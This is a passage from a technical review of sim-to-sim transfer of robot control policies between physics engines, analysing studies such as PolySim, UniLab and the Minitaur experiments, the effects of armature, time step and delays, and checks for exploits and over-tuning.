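The opposite case is older and involves no learning. For *LocoTest*, Giovanni and Yin took nine walking controllers that other researchers had written for ODE and moved them to PhysX, Bullet and Vortex. The controllers used a general method that already worked for different body proportions and walking styles. A first-year graduate student with no experience in simulation or control did the work in four weeks, and the characters could walk as soon as the move was finished.

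Giovanni and Yin measured how far each limb was from its position in ODE, relative to the character's body, and divided the average by the character's height. The deviation was 0.2% to 2.7% in Vortex and 1.2% to 5.9% in Bullet. In PhysX, it was 2% to 15% for eight of the nine styles. The printed figure for the ninth, a cartoonish sneak, is 83%. This may be a misprint for 8.3%, because they say all nine walks looked similar, which is hardly possible with a deviation of 83%. The measure ignores that some characters also walked diagonally because of small differences in their first steps.

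The controllers could absorb such differences because they corrected the motion all the time. PD controllers pulled the joints towards the intended pose, and the character regained its balance by adjusting where it put its feet. Suppose a deviation shrinks to a fraction ρ of its size with each walking cycle, while the new engine adds a fresh deviation d per cycle. The total then settles at

d/(1 − ρ).

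A push test gives a rough value for ρ. Giovanni and Yin pushed the character backwards and sideways with about 290 newtons for a fifth of a second, enough to change the speed of a 70-kilogram person by 0.8 metres per second. Over the next four cycles, the disturbance to the feet shrank by a factor of about 5 in ODE and almost 80 in Vortex, with Bullet and PhysX in between. This puts ρ between about 0.3 and 0.7. If switching engines added a small error every cycle, the total error would therefore level off at no more than about three times the amount added per cycle. If ρ were above 1, the error would keep growing until the character fell.

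The controller also limited the time step more than the engine did, as the next table shows for the normal walk.

| Engine | Largest time step before the simulation became unstable | Largest time step before the character fell |
|---|---|---|
| ODE | 18 ms | 1.6 ms |
| Vortex | 35 ms | 1.6 ms |
| Bullet | 100 ms | 1.3 ms |
| PhysX | 150 ms | 0.9 ms |

The largest time step at which an engine stays stable varies by a factor of eight between the engines, but the character fell at roughly the same time step in all of them. Giovanni and Yin calculated the PD torques outside the engine, from the state at the start of each step, and they name the need for small time steps as a disadvantage of this approach. PhysX stayed stable at the largest time step, but the character fell at a smaller time step in PhysX than in the other engines, so an engine's stability is a poor guide to how well a controller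 will work in it.

The hand-designed walking controllers may have transferred between engines where learned policies failed partly because their test was easier. Giovanni and Yin rebuilt the same character in every engine, with the same friction, and gave the controller the same information. They used a time step of 0.5 milliseconds, a fortieth of Gym's cartpole step, which reduced integration errors. A learned policy might also have transferred under these conditions, especially if it had been trained with varied physics, as humanoid policies are in PolySim, which uses several simulators.

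Walking is a much harder test of an engine than balancing a pole, because every step involves an impact and friction. The same controllers could walk in four engines from 2011, so the physics of Bullet and Gym probably did not differ enough to topple a pole in half a second. The controllers' success does not prove that the engines were accurate, since strong feedback can hide an engine's errors.

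## Humanoid policies moved between current simulators

A humanoid policy can fail in a new simulator even when its inputs come in the right order and units. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid to copy 14 reference motions of varying difficulty. Their software gives the policy the same inputs in every simulator and translates friction, motor gains, gravity and the time step into each simulator's own settings. This should remove most of the mismatches that made the 2020 results on simple tasks hard to interpret.

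Lei and colleagues trained separate policies in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis, then ran each one in all three simulators and in MuJoCo without retraining. In this main test they did not use parameter randomisation, the common practice of varying quantities such as friction and mass during training so that a policy learns to tolerate different values. An attempt failed if the average position error of the robot's body parts exceeded 0.5 metres at any moment. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

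| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Tested in Isaac Sim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |

On average, the policies succeeded in 99% of attempts in the simulator they came from and 30% in the others. Every percentage corresponds to a whole number of attempts out of 140, so Lei and colleagues probably ran each motion ten times. If so, the Isaac Sim policies completed only 5 of 140 attempts in MuJoCo. The error limit was generous, so most of the failures were probably falls, although a robot that stayed upright but drifted half a metre off course may also have failed.

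### Two simulators with the same engine

Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both run on PhysX, but policies trained in Isaac Gym did better in MuJoCo than in Isaac Sim. Policies trained in Isaac Sim succeeded four times as often in Genesis as in Isaac Gym.

A policy may therefore fail to transfer even between simulators that share an engine. NVIDIA no longer develops Isaac Gym, so the two simulators probably use different releases of PhysX, and they may also differ in details such as armature. Testing a policy trained in one PhysX simulator in another can still show whether it depends on such details.

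Isaac Gym was the hardest simulator to move into, with success rates of 4.3% and 14.3% for policies from the other two. No policy in the study came from MuJoCo, so these results don't test the 2020 conclusion that MuJoCo is the best engine to transfer from.

### Training in several simulators at once

A policy trained in one simulator can rely on that simulator's errors without penalty. Boeing and Bräunl (2012), in *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, tried to fix this by evolving robot controllers in several simulators at once, so that a controller had to tolerate the differences between them before it was moved to a physical robot. Their application was apparently an underwater vehicle, for which the forces of the water matter more than contact. The method needs software that can run the same controller in many engines, and Boeing had worked on such software for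 a doctoral thesis, *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer* (2009).

Using several engines makes exploits less profitable. Suppose a trick earns 90 extra points in one engine because of an error there, and costs c points in each of two others. A controller scored on its average over the three engines gains

(90 − 2c)/3 points,

so the trick stops paying once c exceeds 45. The protection is weaker when engines share an error, and two of PolySim's three training simulators run on PhysX.

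PolySim trains a single policy on copies of the robot running in parallel in several simulators. The next table compares this joint training with training in whichever one of those simulators produced the best policy. Every test used a simulator that was not used for training.

| Trained jointly in | Tested in | Joint training | Best single simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | Isaac Gym | 40.0% | 14.3% (Isaac Sim) |
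| Isaac Gym and Genesis | Isaac Sim | 82.9% | 72.1% (Genesis) |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | MuJoCo | 10.0% | 12.1% (Genesis) |
| All three | MuJoCo | 56.4% | 50.0% (Isaac Gym) |

The first row is the most impressive result because the joint success rate is more than twice the sum of the two separate rates. In MuJoCo, however, the same pair did no better than Genesis alone.

In their abstract, Lei and colleagues report that joint training improved success in MuJoCo by 52.8%. That figure is the gain in percentage points over training in Isaac Sim alone, which produced the least success in MuJoCo of the three simulators. Compared with training in Isaac Gym alone, the gain was 6.4 points, or 9 attempts out of 140. Even if the attempts were independent, the standard error of that gain would be about 6 points, so chance could easily explain it.

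A single motion may account for the whole gain over Isaac Gym in the main test. In a separate test of a motion labelled "Kobe", policies trained in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim with parameter randomisation succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo, as did a policy trained in both simulators without randomisation. The policy trained in those two simulators and Genesis succeeded every time. With ten attempts per motion, that is nine more successes, as large as the total gain in the main test. Adding Genesis clearly helped with this motion where parameter randomisation had not, but one motion is too little evidence to show that joint training generally works better than randomisation.

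Joint training looks more useful to someone who doesn't know which simulator to choose. A person who trained in one of the three, picked at random, would get an average success rate of 22% in MuJoCo, compared with 56% from training in all three. Joint training takes longer, however. Each round took 5.0 seconds with all three simulators and 2.1 seconds with Isaac Gym alone, mainly because the software had to wait for Genesis, the slowest.

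Training in one simulator after another worked much less well. Compared with training in a single simulator, it raised success on five motions by less than 5 points when the unseen test simulator was Isaac Sim or Genesis, and lowered it when that simulator was Isaac Gym or MuJoCo. Training in three simulators in sequence was sometimes worse than training in two, even when the test used one of the training simulators. Lei and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

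Training in a second simulator can also improve a policy's performance in the first. Policies trained only in Isaac Gym strayed from the reference motion by an average of 140 millimetres there, and adding Genesis to the training reduced this to 109. The error in the robot's pose relative to its own body rose slightly, from 50 to 52 millimetres, so the improvement was mainly in keeping the robot in the right place. Adding simulators can also lower the success rate. In Isaac Gym, policies trained in all three simulators succeeded in 92.9% of attempts, compared with 100% for policies trained only there.

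### What PolySim's theorem proves

Lei and colleagues also present a theorem that joint training gives a smaller reality gap than any single simulator. They define a simulator's gap, G, as the largest difference between the score a policy gets there and the score it would get in reality, over all the policies under consideration. They begin with an upper limit on the gap:

G ≤ C·Δ

Here Δ is the simulator's largest error in predicting the next state, over all states and actions. C is a constant that depends on how far into the future the score extends and how sharply it changes between similar states.

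The theorem treats joint training as training in a mixture, which picks one simulator at random for each time step. Simulator i is picked with probability, or weight, wᵢ. The proof assumes that some mixture has a smaller Δ than any individual simulator. Lei and colleagues illustrate this assumption with a diagram in which reality lies among the simulators, so a blend comes closer to it than any one simulator does.

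That picture is misleading when the real outcome is nearly certain, as it often is for a robot over one short time step. Suppose a real foot slips by 3 millimetres where one simulator predicts 2 and another predicts 4. An equal mixture of the two predicts 2 half the time and 4 half the time, never the average of 3, so it is always wrong by 1 millimetre, as each simulator is. The theorem measures error with the Wasserstein distance, which in this case equals the average size of the error, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel.

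A mixture can still help if its members make errors in different situations. Suppose simulator A is exact when a foot lands but wrong by 4 millimetres when it slides, and simulator B is exact when the foot slides but wrong by 4 millimetres when it lands. Each has a Δ of 4. An equal mixture has an average error of 2 in both situations, so its Δ is 2. The assumption holds in cases like this, but someone would need to measure the real robot's motion to know whether PolySim's simulators fit the pattern.

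The mixture's error also depends on its weights. If A were wrong by 1 millimetre everywhere and B by 4, an equal mixture would have a Δ of 2.5, worse than A alone. The proof uses the best possible weights, which nobody can calculate without knowing how the real robot moves. In training, the weights depend on how many simulated robots the experimenter assigns to each simulator. Each robot also stays in one simulator during training, whereas the theorem's mixture can switch at every step.

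Even with the best weights, the proof shows only that the mixture has a smaller upper limit on G, which doesn't guarantee a smaller G. To conclude that G is smaller, Lei and colleagues claim that single simulators nearly reach their own limits, which is not true in general. For example, a simulator that badly mispredicts a loose cable on the robot's back has a large Δ, but G is zero if the cable affects neither the robot's balance nor its score.

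The argument therefore supports the weaker claim in the paper's abstract, that a mixture can have a tighter upper bound. A small G also means only that simulated scores are close to real ones, so a policy that falls over both in simulation and in reality has no gap.

### Two-way transfer between MuJoCo and MotrixSim

*UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that simulates robots on ordinary processors and uses a graphics processor only for learning. It works with MuJoCoUni, a version of MuJoCo that runs many simulations together, and MotrixSim, a newer engine from the company Motphys. Jia and colleagues, some of whom work at Motphys, trained one G1 policy per task in each engine and ran each policy 100 times in both engines.

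The table gives results in the original engine first, then in the other engine. An attempt succeeded if it finished without triggering any of the task's stopping rules. The joint error is the average distance between the robot's joints and their reference positions. The walking task has no reference positions, so it has no joint error.

| Task | Trained in | Success | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
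| Walking | MuJoCo | 100% → 100% | None |
| Walking | MotrixSim | 100% → 100% | None |
| Dance | MuJoCo | 100% → 100% | 19.7 → 20.4 mm |
| Dance | MotrixSim | 100% → 100% | 21.7 → 21.9 mm |
| Shuttle run | MuJoCo | 97% → 91% | 51.9 → 53.2 mm |
| Shuttle run | MotrixSim | 100% → 92% | 51.5 → 56.8 mm |
| Wall flip | MuJoCo | 100% → 100% | 43.1 → 62.0 mm |
| Wall flip | MotrixSim | 100% → 100% | 44.7 → 59.6 mm |

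These policies transferred far better than PolySim's, on the same robot and without heavy parameter randomisation. Jia and colleagues, for example, did not vary gravity or the robot's mass or motor gains when training the dance. Learned humanoid policies can therefore behave almost the same way in two engines.

The two engines are closely related, however. MotrixSim uses joint coordinates, as MuJoCo does, and its documentation claims high compatibility with MuJoCo's robot model format. A policy is less likely to fail in a new simulator that models the robot similarly. MotrixSim has its own constraint solver, so its contact forces may differ from MuJoCo's, but Jia and colleagues did not measure how far the engines differ on the same motion. Without that measurement, it is hard to tell whether the policies were robust or the test was easy.

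In the wall flip, the MuJoCo policy's joint error grew by 44% in MotrixSim, but the success rate did not reflect this. No attempt failed, because the stopping rules allowed height errors of up to half a metre. With a stricter limit, the same motions might have counted as failures. The shuttle run was the only task in which changing the engine caused more attempts to fail. Only one policy was trained in each engine for each task, so a second training run might give a somewhat different result.

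### A grasping policy moved from PhysX to Newton

Grasping depends more on the details of contact than dancing does. Qiu, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization*, trained a robot arm in PhysX to pick up mugs by the handle. The policy, AnyMug, succeeded with 93.2% of upright mugs and 94.2% of upside-down ones. Without retraining, it succeeded in 85.2% to 90.0% of attempts in Newton, depending on the mug's position and how much the researchers varied the arm's starting height.

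The policy did less of the task in Newton than these numbers imply. Qiu and colleagues replaced the collision shapes of the finger pads and mug handle with simpler ones. The policy moved the gripper to the handle and determined when the gripper closed. The software then checked that both sides of the gripper were touching the handle, and a standard routine stabilised the grasp and lifted the mug. The test is therefore good evidence that the approach and the timing of the grasp transferred, but much weaker evidence about whether the grasp would hold in Newton with the original shapes.

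The policy's design also made it less sensitive to many differences between engines. AnyMug receives an overhead view of the mug, always turned so that the handle points the same way. It outputs a small gripper movement twelve times per second, and a separate controller calculates the joint movements. If a joint responds a little differently in Newton, the policy can correct the gripper's position with its next output. A humanoid policy that sends a target to each of 29 joints depends more directly on how those joints respond.

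The changes in starting height had no consistent effect. For upright mugs, success was 89.2% with the smallest variation, 85.4% with the middle one and 90.0% with the largest. This is plausible for a policy that keeps correcting its position, but it also means the variation was not a severe test.

Newton offers other solvers besides MuJoCo's, and when it uses MuJoCo's, it always sets one of the contact settings to zero, according to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*. Qiu and colleagues do not say which solver they used, so we cannot infer from their result how well the policy would transfer from PhysX to any particular contact model.

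### What success in a second simulator predicts

Genesis AI's *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* points out that when a policy is trained and tested in the same simulator, a higher score may mean that the policy is better or only that it fits that simulator more closely. A policy that also works in an independent simulator probably doesn't depend on an error found only in the first.

How much this says about the real robot depends on how often bad policies pass. Let p be the share of policies that would work on the robot, a the chance that such a policy passes the second simulator, and b the chance that a policy which would fail on the robot passes anyway. The chance that a policy which passes will work is

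p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

Suppose half of all policies would work on the robot, and 90% of those pass. A pass then raises the chance of real success from 50% to 75% if 30% of the other policies also pass, but only to 53% if 80% of them do. The second case is likely when both simulators leave out the same things, such as worn gears, dragging cables or motor delays. None of the three studies measured b, because none counted how many passing policies failed on the robot.

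PolySim's results allow a rough check of how well a second simulator ranks policies, if we treat MuJoCo as the real world. In Isaac Sim, the Genesis policies succeeded in 72.1% of attempts and the Isaac Gym policies in 32.1%, but in MuJoCo the Isaac Gym policies succeeded four times as often as the Genesis ones. Testing in Genesis would have been just as misleading about the Isaac Sim policies, which succeeded in 60.0% of attempts there and 3.6% in MuJoCo. These are only three groups of policies, but they show that one extra simulator can rank them in the wrong order.

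Research on vehicles has also found differences between simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) cites a comparison in which two driving simulators gave different results for when a pedestrian-detection system would cause safety violations. In Duckietown's *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real Transfer for Small Autonomous Vehicles*, Jurriaan Buitenweg trained driving policies in the detailed simulator CARLA and tested them in a simpler one. Those tests roughly predicted how the policies would do on a real vehicle, but not reliably enough to replace real tests. Training in the simpler simulator and testing in CARLA worked much less well.

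A second simulator also becomes a less independent test each time developers use it to choose between policies. If they keep adjusting the training until a policy passes in MuJoCo, they are fitting the policy to MuJoCo too, and would need another simulator or the robot for an independent test.

The real-robot evidence from the three studies is thin. Lei and colleagues report that their jointly trained policies all worked on a physical G1, but they don't say how many attempts they made. They also used parameter randomisation and did not test policies trained in a single simulator, so we can't tell whether the policies worked because of joint training. Jia and colleagues show six tasks on real robots but give no success rates.

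Only AnyMug reports numbers. In its tests, a real arm picked up upright mugs in 8 of 10 attempts and upside-down mugs in 8 of 10. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for each position is about 49% to 94%. The success rates in Newton fall within that range, but the range is wide enough to include a rate of 50% too.

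## Which differences between engines make policies fail

Most transfer tests change many things at once. When PolySim's policies fell over in a new simulator, the contact model, the solver, the time step and the details of the robot may all have changed, so we can't tell from the success rates which change mattered. A few experiments come closer to changing one thing at a time.

### The same commands in DART and MuJoCo

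Yu, Liu and Turk (2018), in *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, started a simulated one-legged hopper in the same state in DART and in MuJoCo, then sent it the same sequence of random motor commands. Its torso and foot reached notably different positions and velocities in the two engines. Scrambled policy inputs can't explain the difference, because no policy was choosing the commands.

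The paper lists three major differences between DART and MuJoCo. Contact is hard in DART and soft in MuJoCo. DART enforces joint limits exactly, while MuJoCo lets a joint pass its limit before pulling it back, so a policy that rests the ankle against its limit gets rigid support in DART and springy support in MuJoCo. MuJoCo also adds armature (extra inertia) at each joint, which DART does not model.

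The test doesn't show how much each of the three differences contributed. Repeating the run with MuJoCo's armature set to zero would have removed one of them, but the paper describes no such run. A large gap late in the run may also have grown from a tiny one at an early contact.

Another of their experiments isolates softness better. They trained hopper policies with a rigid foot and moved them to a hopper with a deformable foot, using DART for both. None of the three standard methods they tried could move the soft-footed hopper forward without a fall. A deformable foot makes the ground's push build up more gradually, as MuJoCo's soft contact does, although MuJoCo's soft contact applies whatever the foot is made of. A change of this kind was enough to make these policies fail within a single engine.

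### Searching a family of policies

Yu, Liu and Turk's own method succeeded in both hopper tests. They trained one neural network that receives the robot's measurements and also a list of physical values, μ, such as friction and mass:

motor command = π(measurements, μ)

During training in DART, each attempt used a new random μ, and the network received the true values, so each μ gives a different policy. A policy for low friction may produce a cautious walk, and one for high friction may produce a run.

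In MuJoCo, a search algorithm chose μ for the network. It tried a batch of values, kept those that earned the most reward, and drew the next batch near them. The network's weights stayed fixed, so the search had to find only a few numbers.

Yu and colleagues compared this with a single policy trained on varied physics, a policy that also received its last ten observations, and a policy that used those observations to estimate μ. To make the comparison fair, they trained these three further in MuJoCo for as many steps as the search used.

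None of the four methods produced a good hopper in MuJoCo when training varied only the foot's mass and bounciness. When training also varied friction, the torso's mass and joint strength, the family search succeeded and the other three methods still failed. Varying ten quantities gave much the same result as varying these five.

Those quantities did not include armature or contact softness, so the best μ can't have described MuJoCo correctly. It was the setting that happened to produce behaviour that worked in MuJoCo. The best-fitting friction values for the thrown cube likewise differed from the measured one. Training in DART had apparently produced a way of hopping that suited MuJoCo, but the reward in DART gave no reason to pick it.

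The search needs reward from the new engine, and on a physical robot every bad guess could cause a fall. It had an advantage only on the hopper. The single policy trained on varied physics did about as well on a two-legged walker, and the policy that estimated μ did about as well on the half-cheetah. All of these results come from three training runs per method.

### How armature changes a joint

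A torque τ accelerates a joint with inertia I and armature A by

q̈ = τ/(I + A).

A wrong armature setting can sharply reduce the acceleration of light joints while barely affecting heavy ones. If an ankle has an inertia of 0.005 kg·m², a torque of 1 newton-metre accelerates it by 200 radians per second squared. Adding an armature of 0.005 kg·m² reduces that to 100. The same armature would reduce the acceleration of a hip with an inertia of 0.1 kg·m² by only about 5%.

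An armature of 0.005 is plausible. A rotor with inertia J behind a gearbox with ratio N adds N²·J to the joint's inertia, so a rotor of 0.00005 kg·m² with 10:1 gearing gives that value.

The change also affects how a PD controller settles. With a stiffness of 20 newton-metres per radian and a damping of 0.5 newton-metre-seconds per radian, the light ankle overshoots a new target angle by about 2%, or by 12% with the armature added. When the armature is present, a policy trained without it may put the foot down before the ankle has stopped swinging. The problem would not show up in a robot standing still, because armature doesn't affect the torque needed to hold a pose.

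In *SKooP*, D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained Cyberdog 2, a four-legged robot, to rise and walk on its hind legs in Isaac Gym, then tested it in MuJoCo. They note that Isaac Gym sets armature to zero by default, and that "in Mujoco this causes failure".

The failure seems to come from using zero armature in MuJoCo itself, rather than from training without armature. D'Elia and colleagues report that policies trained with zero armature completed MuJoCo tests at armatures of 0.002 and 0.005. They don't describe the failure further. Numerical instability is a plausible cause, since a joint with little inertia vibrates quickly. PhysX's joint drive may handle such joints better because it is implicit. Calculating damping implicitly made a large difference in the 2015 grasp test.

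If so, copying every number from one engine to the other would have broken the simulation, because a value that is harmless in one engine can be unusable in another. The aim should be to match how the joint moves.

Even in the successful runs, the squared error in the robot's turning rate was 1.8 to 3.2 times as large in MuJoCo as in Isaac Gym across all six test conditions. The error in its linear velocity was slightly smaller in MuJoCo every time. Changing the armature from 0.002 to 0.005 hardly affected the turning error in MuJoCo, so something else probably caused it, possibly the way each engine resists the twisting of a foot on the ground.

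### The time step

Fu, He and colleagues (2026) changed the time step within a single engine, MuJoCo, in their paper on *PhySA*, a method for training a simulated humanoid to walk more smoothly. They measured roughness mainly by joint acceleration. MuJoCo normally divides each 15-millisecond interval of this task into five steps of 3 milliseconds. The researchers retrained the humanoid with steps of 1/60 of a second (16.7 milliseconds) and report that the policy still made the same number of decisions per simulated second. Joint acceleration, averaged over three training runs, rose almost fivefold.

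They attribute this to short steps averaging out the spikes caused by contact. When a foot lands, a simulation with 3-millisecond steps can raise and lower the contact force several times before the policy acts again, while one with a 16.7-millisecond step applies a single force for the whole interval.

New policies were trained at the longer time step, so the fivefold increase reflects both the step itself and whatever those policies learned to do. Running one finished policy at both steps would have separated the two effects. The experiment shows that the time step can greatly change what training produces, even with the same engine, robot and reward.

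The simulator also affects the size of rewards based on joint acceleration, such as the penalty in PhySA. In Isaac Lab, the smoothness term was worth only 0.0016 points per step until the researchers multiplied its weight by 50 to 60. A reward copied to a new simulator may therefore have almost no effect, even if it runs without errors.

Fu and colleagues blame the time step for much of PhySA's failure to produce smoother walking in Isaac Lab, where joint acceleration fell by only 1% to 2% compared with the baseline. This explanation is harder to accept because PhySA may not have improved much on the baseline in MuJoCo either. The 59.5% reduction they first saw there came from a single training run, and three new runs gave 7.2%, which could easily be chance. PhySA did reduce joint acceleration by 26% to 32% compared with three other methods in MuJoCo, but with shorter episodes.

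### Motors and delays

Some policies fail for reasons unrelated to contact. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained policies for the four-legged Minitaur in PyBullet and then ran them on the physical robot. Erwin Coumans, Bullet's author, was on the team, so the failures probably didn't come from unfamiliarity with the engine.

One problem was Bullet's built-in motor. Its solver looks for a torque that makes

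k_p·(target angle − next angle) + k_d·(target speed − next speed) = 0,

where "next" means at the end of the time step, and k_p and k_d are the controller's gains. A real motor controller has to use the angle and speed it has just measured. With large gains, the simulated motor stays stable while the real one oscillates. A policy trained with the simulated motor can therefore demand sharp corrections that the robot cannot make.

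Tan and colleagues replaced the built-in motor with a model of an ideal electric motor, whose torque is proportional to its current. The real Minitaur still often sank to its feet or couldn't lift them, while the same controller worked in simulation. A real motor's torque levels off as the current rises, so the team fitted a curve with that shape.

Yu and colleagues later reproduced the effect entirely inside Bullet. They kept the engine and the robot the same, but trained policies with the straight-line motor model and tested them with the fitted curve. The policy trained on varied physics (25 quantities) still tended to sink to the ground, as the real robot had. The family search found a policy that worked. The experiment isolates one cause about as cleanly as any in the literature. That cause was a motor model that a user could have put in any of the five engines.

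The other problem was latency, the delay between a command and the measurement of its effect. Bullet applies commands and reports measurements immediately. On the Minitaur, the delay was 3 milliseconds for the motor controller and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer running the policy.

A delay weakens damping. If a controller with stiffness K and damping b acts on measurements that are T seconds old, then for a short delay its effective damping is roughly

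b − K·T.

With a stiffness K of 50 newton-metres per radian and a damping b of 0.5 newton-metre-seconds per radian, the effective damping reaches zero at a delay of about 10 milliseconds. The controller would be stable at a delay of 3 milliseconds but would oscillate with growing amplitude at 15 milliseconds. In a simulator without delay, it always looks stable.

The learned controllers worked on the real robot only when the simulation included both the motor model and the delay. With both, the Minitaur galloped at 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 in reality. Neither addition changed Bullet's contact solver, and the researchers left its contact settings at their defaults, apart from friction.

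In the DART-to-MuJoCo tests, Yu and colleagues added a delay of 8 milliseconds to the walker in MuJoCo and 50 milliseconds to the half-cheetah, but none to the hopper. Any losses on the walker and half-cheetah therefore come from the change of engine and the delay together.

### Why training favours overrated policies

Training keeps the policy that scores highest in the engine, and a policy can score highest because it is good or because the engine's errors raise its score. These errors would matter less if they affected all policies equally.

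Suppose policy A would earn 80 points in a perfect engine and policy B 60, but the training engine scores A correctly and gives B 30 points too many. Training therefore selects B, which scores 90. In a second engine without that error, B scores only 60, and A would have been the better choice.

The same thing happens when the engine has no overall tendency to overrate. Take a group of policies that all deserve 100 points, and let the engine's scores err in either direction with a standard deviation of 10. The best score in the group will then be too high by about

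- 15 points with 10 policies,
- 25 points with 100 policies,
- 32 points with 1,000 policies.

A longer search therefore finds a winner whose score is more inflated. In practice, policies also differ in real skill. If skill varies as much as the engine's error does, about half of the winner's lead over the average policy comes from error. The winner should lose that half in an engine with unrelated errors, even if it uses no identifiable trick.

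Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, brought a measure of this problem to robot learning under the name simulation optimisation bias. Let J(θ, ξ) be the score of policy θ in a simulator with physical values ξ, and let E be the average over all plausible values. The bias of a policy is

G(θ) = max E[J(θ′, ξ)] − E[J(θ, ξ)],

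where the maximum is over all policies θ′. It measures how far the policy falls short of the one that does best on average. It can't be negative, because no policy beats the best one.

A later paper, *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), explains the bias with a catapult that may be on Mars or Venus. In a simple version, each planet is equally likely, the target is 10 metres away, and the score is minus the distance by which the shot misses. Ignoring air resistance, a shot at 45 degrees travels v²/g, where v is the launch speed and g is the gravitational acceleration, 3.71 m/s² on Mars and 8.87 m/s² on Venus.

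A catapult trained only on a simulated Venus learns to hit the target exactly, so its apparent miss is zero. On Mars the same shot flies 23.9 metres, so its average miss over both planets is 7.0 metres. The best single setting, the one tuned for Mars, misses by 2.9 metres on average. The Venus catapult's bias is the difference, about 4 metres, which can't be detected from its training score.

In practice, no one can calculate the true maximum, so Muratore and colleagues estimate an upper limit. They train a candidate policy on several sampled simulators, then train other policies on new samples, starting each from the candidate. If these policies clearly outperform the candidate on their own samples, the candidate was fitted too closely to the simulators it was trained on. The procedure repeats with more simulators until the estimated limit falls below a chosen threshold.

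They also ran policies in two engines, Vortex and Bullet. A robot arm had to keep a ball at the centre of a plate, and the researchers made the two simulations as similar as they could. Learned policies did worse in the engine they had not trained in, and varying the physics during training made the drop smaller. A conventional controller, calculated from the equations of motion, did well in both. Nobody had selected it by its score in either engine, so it could not have been fitted to their errors, though a simple formula may also tolerate differences between engines better.

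In this test, Muratore and colleagues measured the drop in score between engines, not the bias. The definition of the bias requires both sets of simulators to come from the same range of physical values, and they point out that changing the engine breaks this rule because engines process quantities such as friction coefficients differently.

The Minitaur experiments show how controllers selected in simulation perform on a real robot. Tan and colleagues trained 100 trotting controllers in each of three versions of the simulation, then ran the three with the highest simulated scores from each version three times each on the robot. All nine did well in simulation. Those from the basic simulation did poorly on the robot, even when random pushes during training had made them more robust. Those from the simulation with the better motor model and delay scored about as well on the robot as in simulation.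 The researchers did not test average controllers on the robot, so the results don't show how much selecting the top three added to the gap between simulated and real scores.

Whether a policy fails also depends on its goal. For each robot, *Protective Policy Transfer* (Yu, Liu and Turk, 2020) trained two policies in DART, one to move fast and one only to avoid falling, and tested both in MuJoCo with added delay. The table shows the share of its DART score that each policy kept.

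| Policy | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move fast | 29% | 14% | 39% |
| Avoid falling | 99% | 94% | 95% |

The engines, robots and delays were the same for both policies, so the move from DART to MuJoCo can't by itself explain the large losses. A fast gait depends on the exact timing and force of every impact, while a robot that just stands depends little on either. The comparison slightly favors the cautious policies, because most of their reward was for staying up.

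### Checks for each cause

A policy may fail to transfer because it exploits a flaw in the first engine, because it is over-tuned to that engine, or because the second simulation has the wrong settings. Each problem needs a different fix, but a falling robot looks much the same in all three cases.

It makes sense to check the settings first, because wrong settings can produce the same failures as the other two causes. PhySA's reward function gave the humanoid a bonus for keeping its torso above 1.1 metres, and Fu and colleagues applied the same rule to the Unitree G1, whose standing height is 0.793 metres. The G1 could never earn the bonus and took a penalty of 10 points at every step. Once they scaled the threshold to the robot, the bonus applied 94.1% of the time. PhySA still produced no significant improvement, so the wrong setting was not the only problem.

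An experimenter could adapt the random-command test of Yu and colleagues to find where two engines differ, by hanging the robot in the air in both and moving one joint at a time. A swapped input or a reversed sign would show immediately, and an ankle with 0.005 of missing armature would start twice as fast. Dropping the robot with its joints held still would then test contact. A difference that appears before the first impact can't come from contact, but one that first appears at impact is likely caused by the contact model or its settings.

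An experimenter can test for over-tuning by staying in the original engine and varying one quantity at a time within the range plausible for the real robot. Tan and colleagues varied the Minitaur's inertia from 50% to 150% of its normal value. A controller trained without varied physics reached a higher peak score than one trained with it, but its score could drop sharply when the inertia differed from its training value. The controller trained with varied physics scored about the same across the range.

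A policy's inputs can also cause it to be over-tuned to the simulator. Minitaur controllers that received 12 measurements scored higher in simulation than those that received four, but lower on the robot. Tan and colleagues think the larger set made the robot more likely to encounter situations not covered in training. Varying friction or mass might not reveal this kind of over-tuning, so retraining with fewer inputs is also worthwhile.

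To test for an exploit, the experimenter runs the finished policy at half the time step, with the same interval between its decisions. Suppose a robot runs at 4 metres per second with an 8-millisecond step and at 3 with a 4-millisecond step. If the error is proportional to the step, its speed with a vanishingly small step would be

2 × 3 − 4 = 2 metres per second,

so half of its original speed came from the step. A third run at 2 milliseconds should then give 2.5, and any other result means that the simple rule doesn't hold.

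The test is fair only if contacts keep the same stiffness k and damping b. In engines that use ERP and CFM, this means recalculating both for each time step h:

ERP = h·k/(h·k + b), CFM = 1/(h·k + b).

For example, an ERP of 0.2 and a CFM of 0.0001 at 10 milliseconds become 0.111 and 0.000111 at 5 milliseconds.

Some exploits still work with a smaller time step, because the error is in the model or, as with PhysX's false contacts, in collision detection. An energy audit can catch these. If a 30-kilogram robot jumps from rest and raises its centre of mass by half a metre, it needs at least 147 joules. If its motors did only 60 joules of work and it had no loaded springs, the engine added at least 87 joules. Such an audit, with a similar one for momentum, could have shown how PyBullet's humanoid flew. No published transfer study appears to include one.

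The next table shows what each check should find if only one cause is present.

| Check | Exploit | Over-tuning | Wrong settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the settings in the second engine | Still fails if that engine lacks the error | Still fails if other differences remain | Works |
| Halve the time step in the first engine | Reward falls if the error depends on the step | Little change | Little change |
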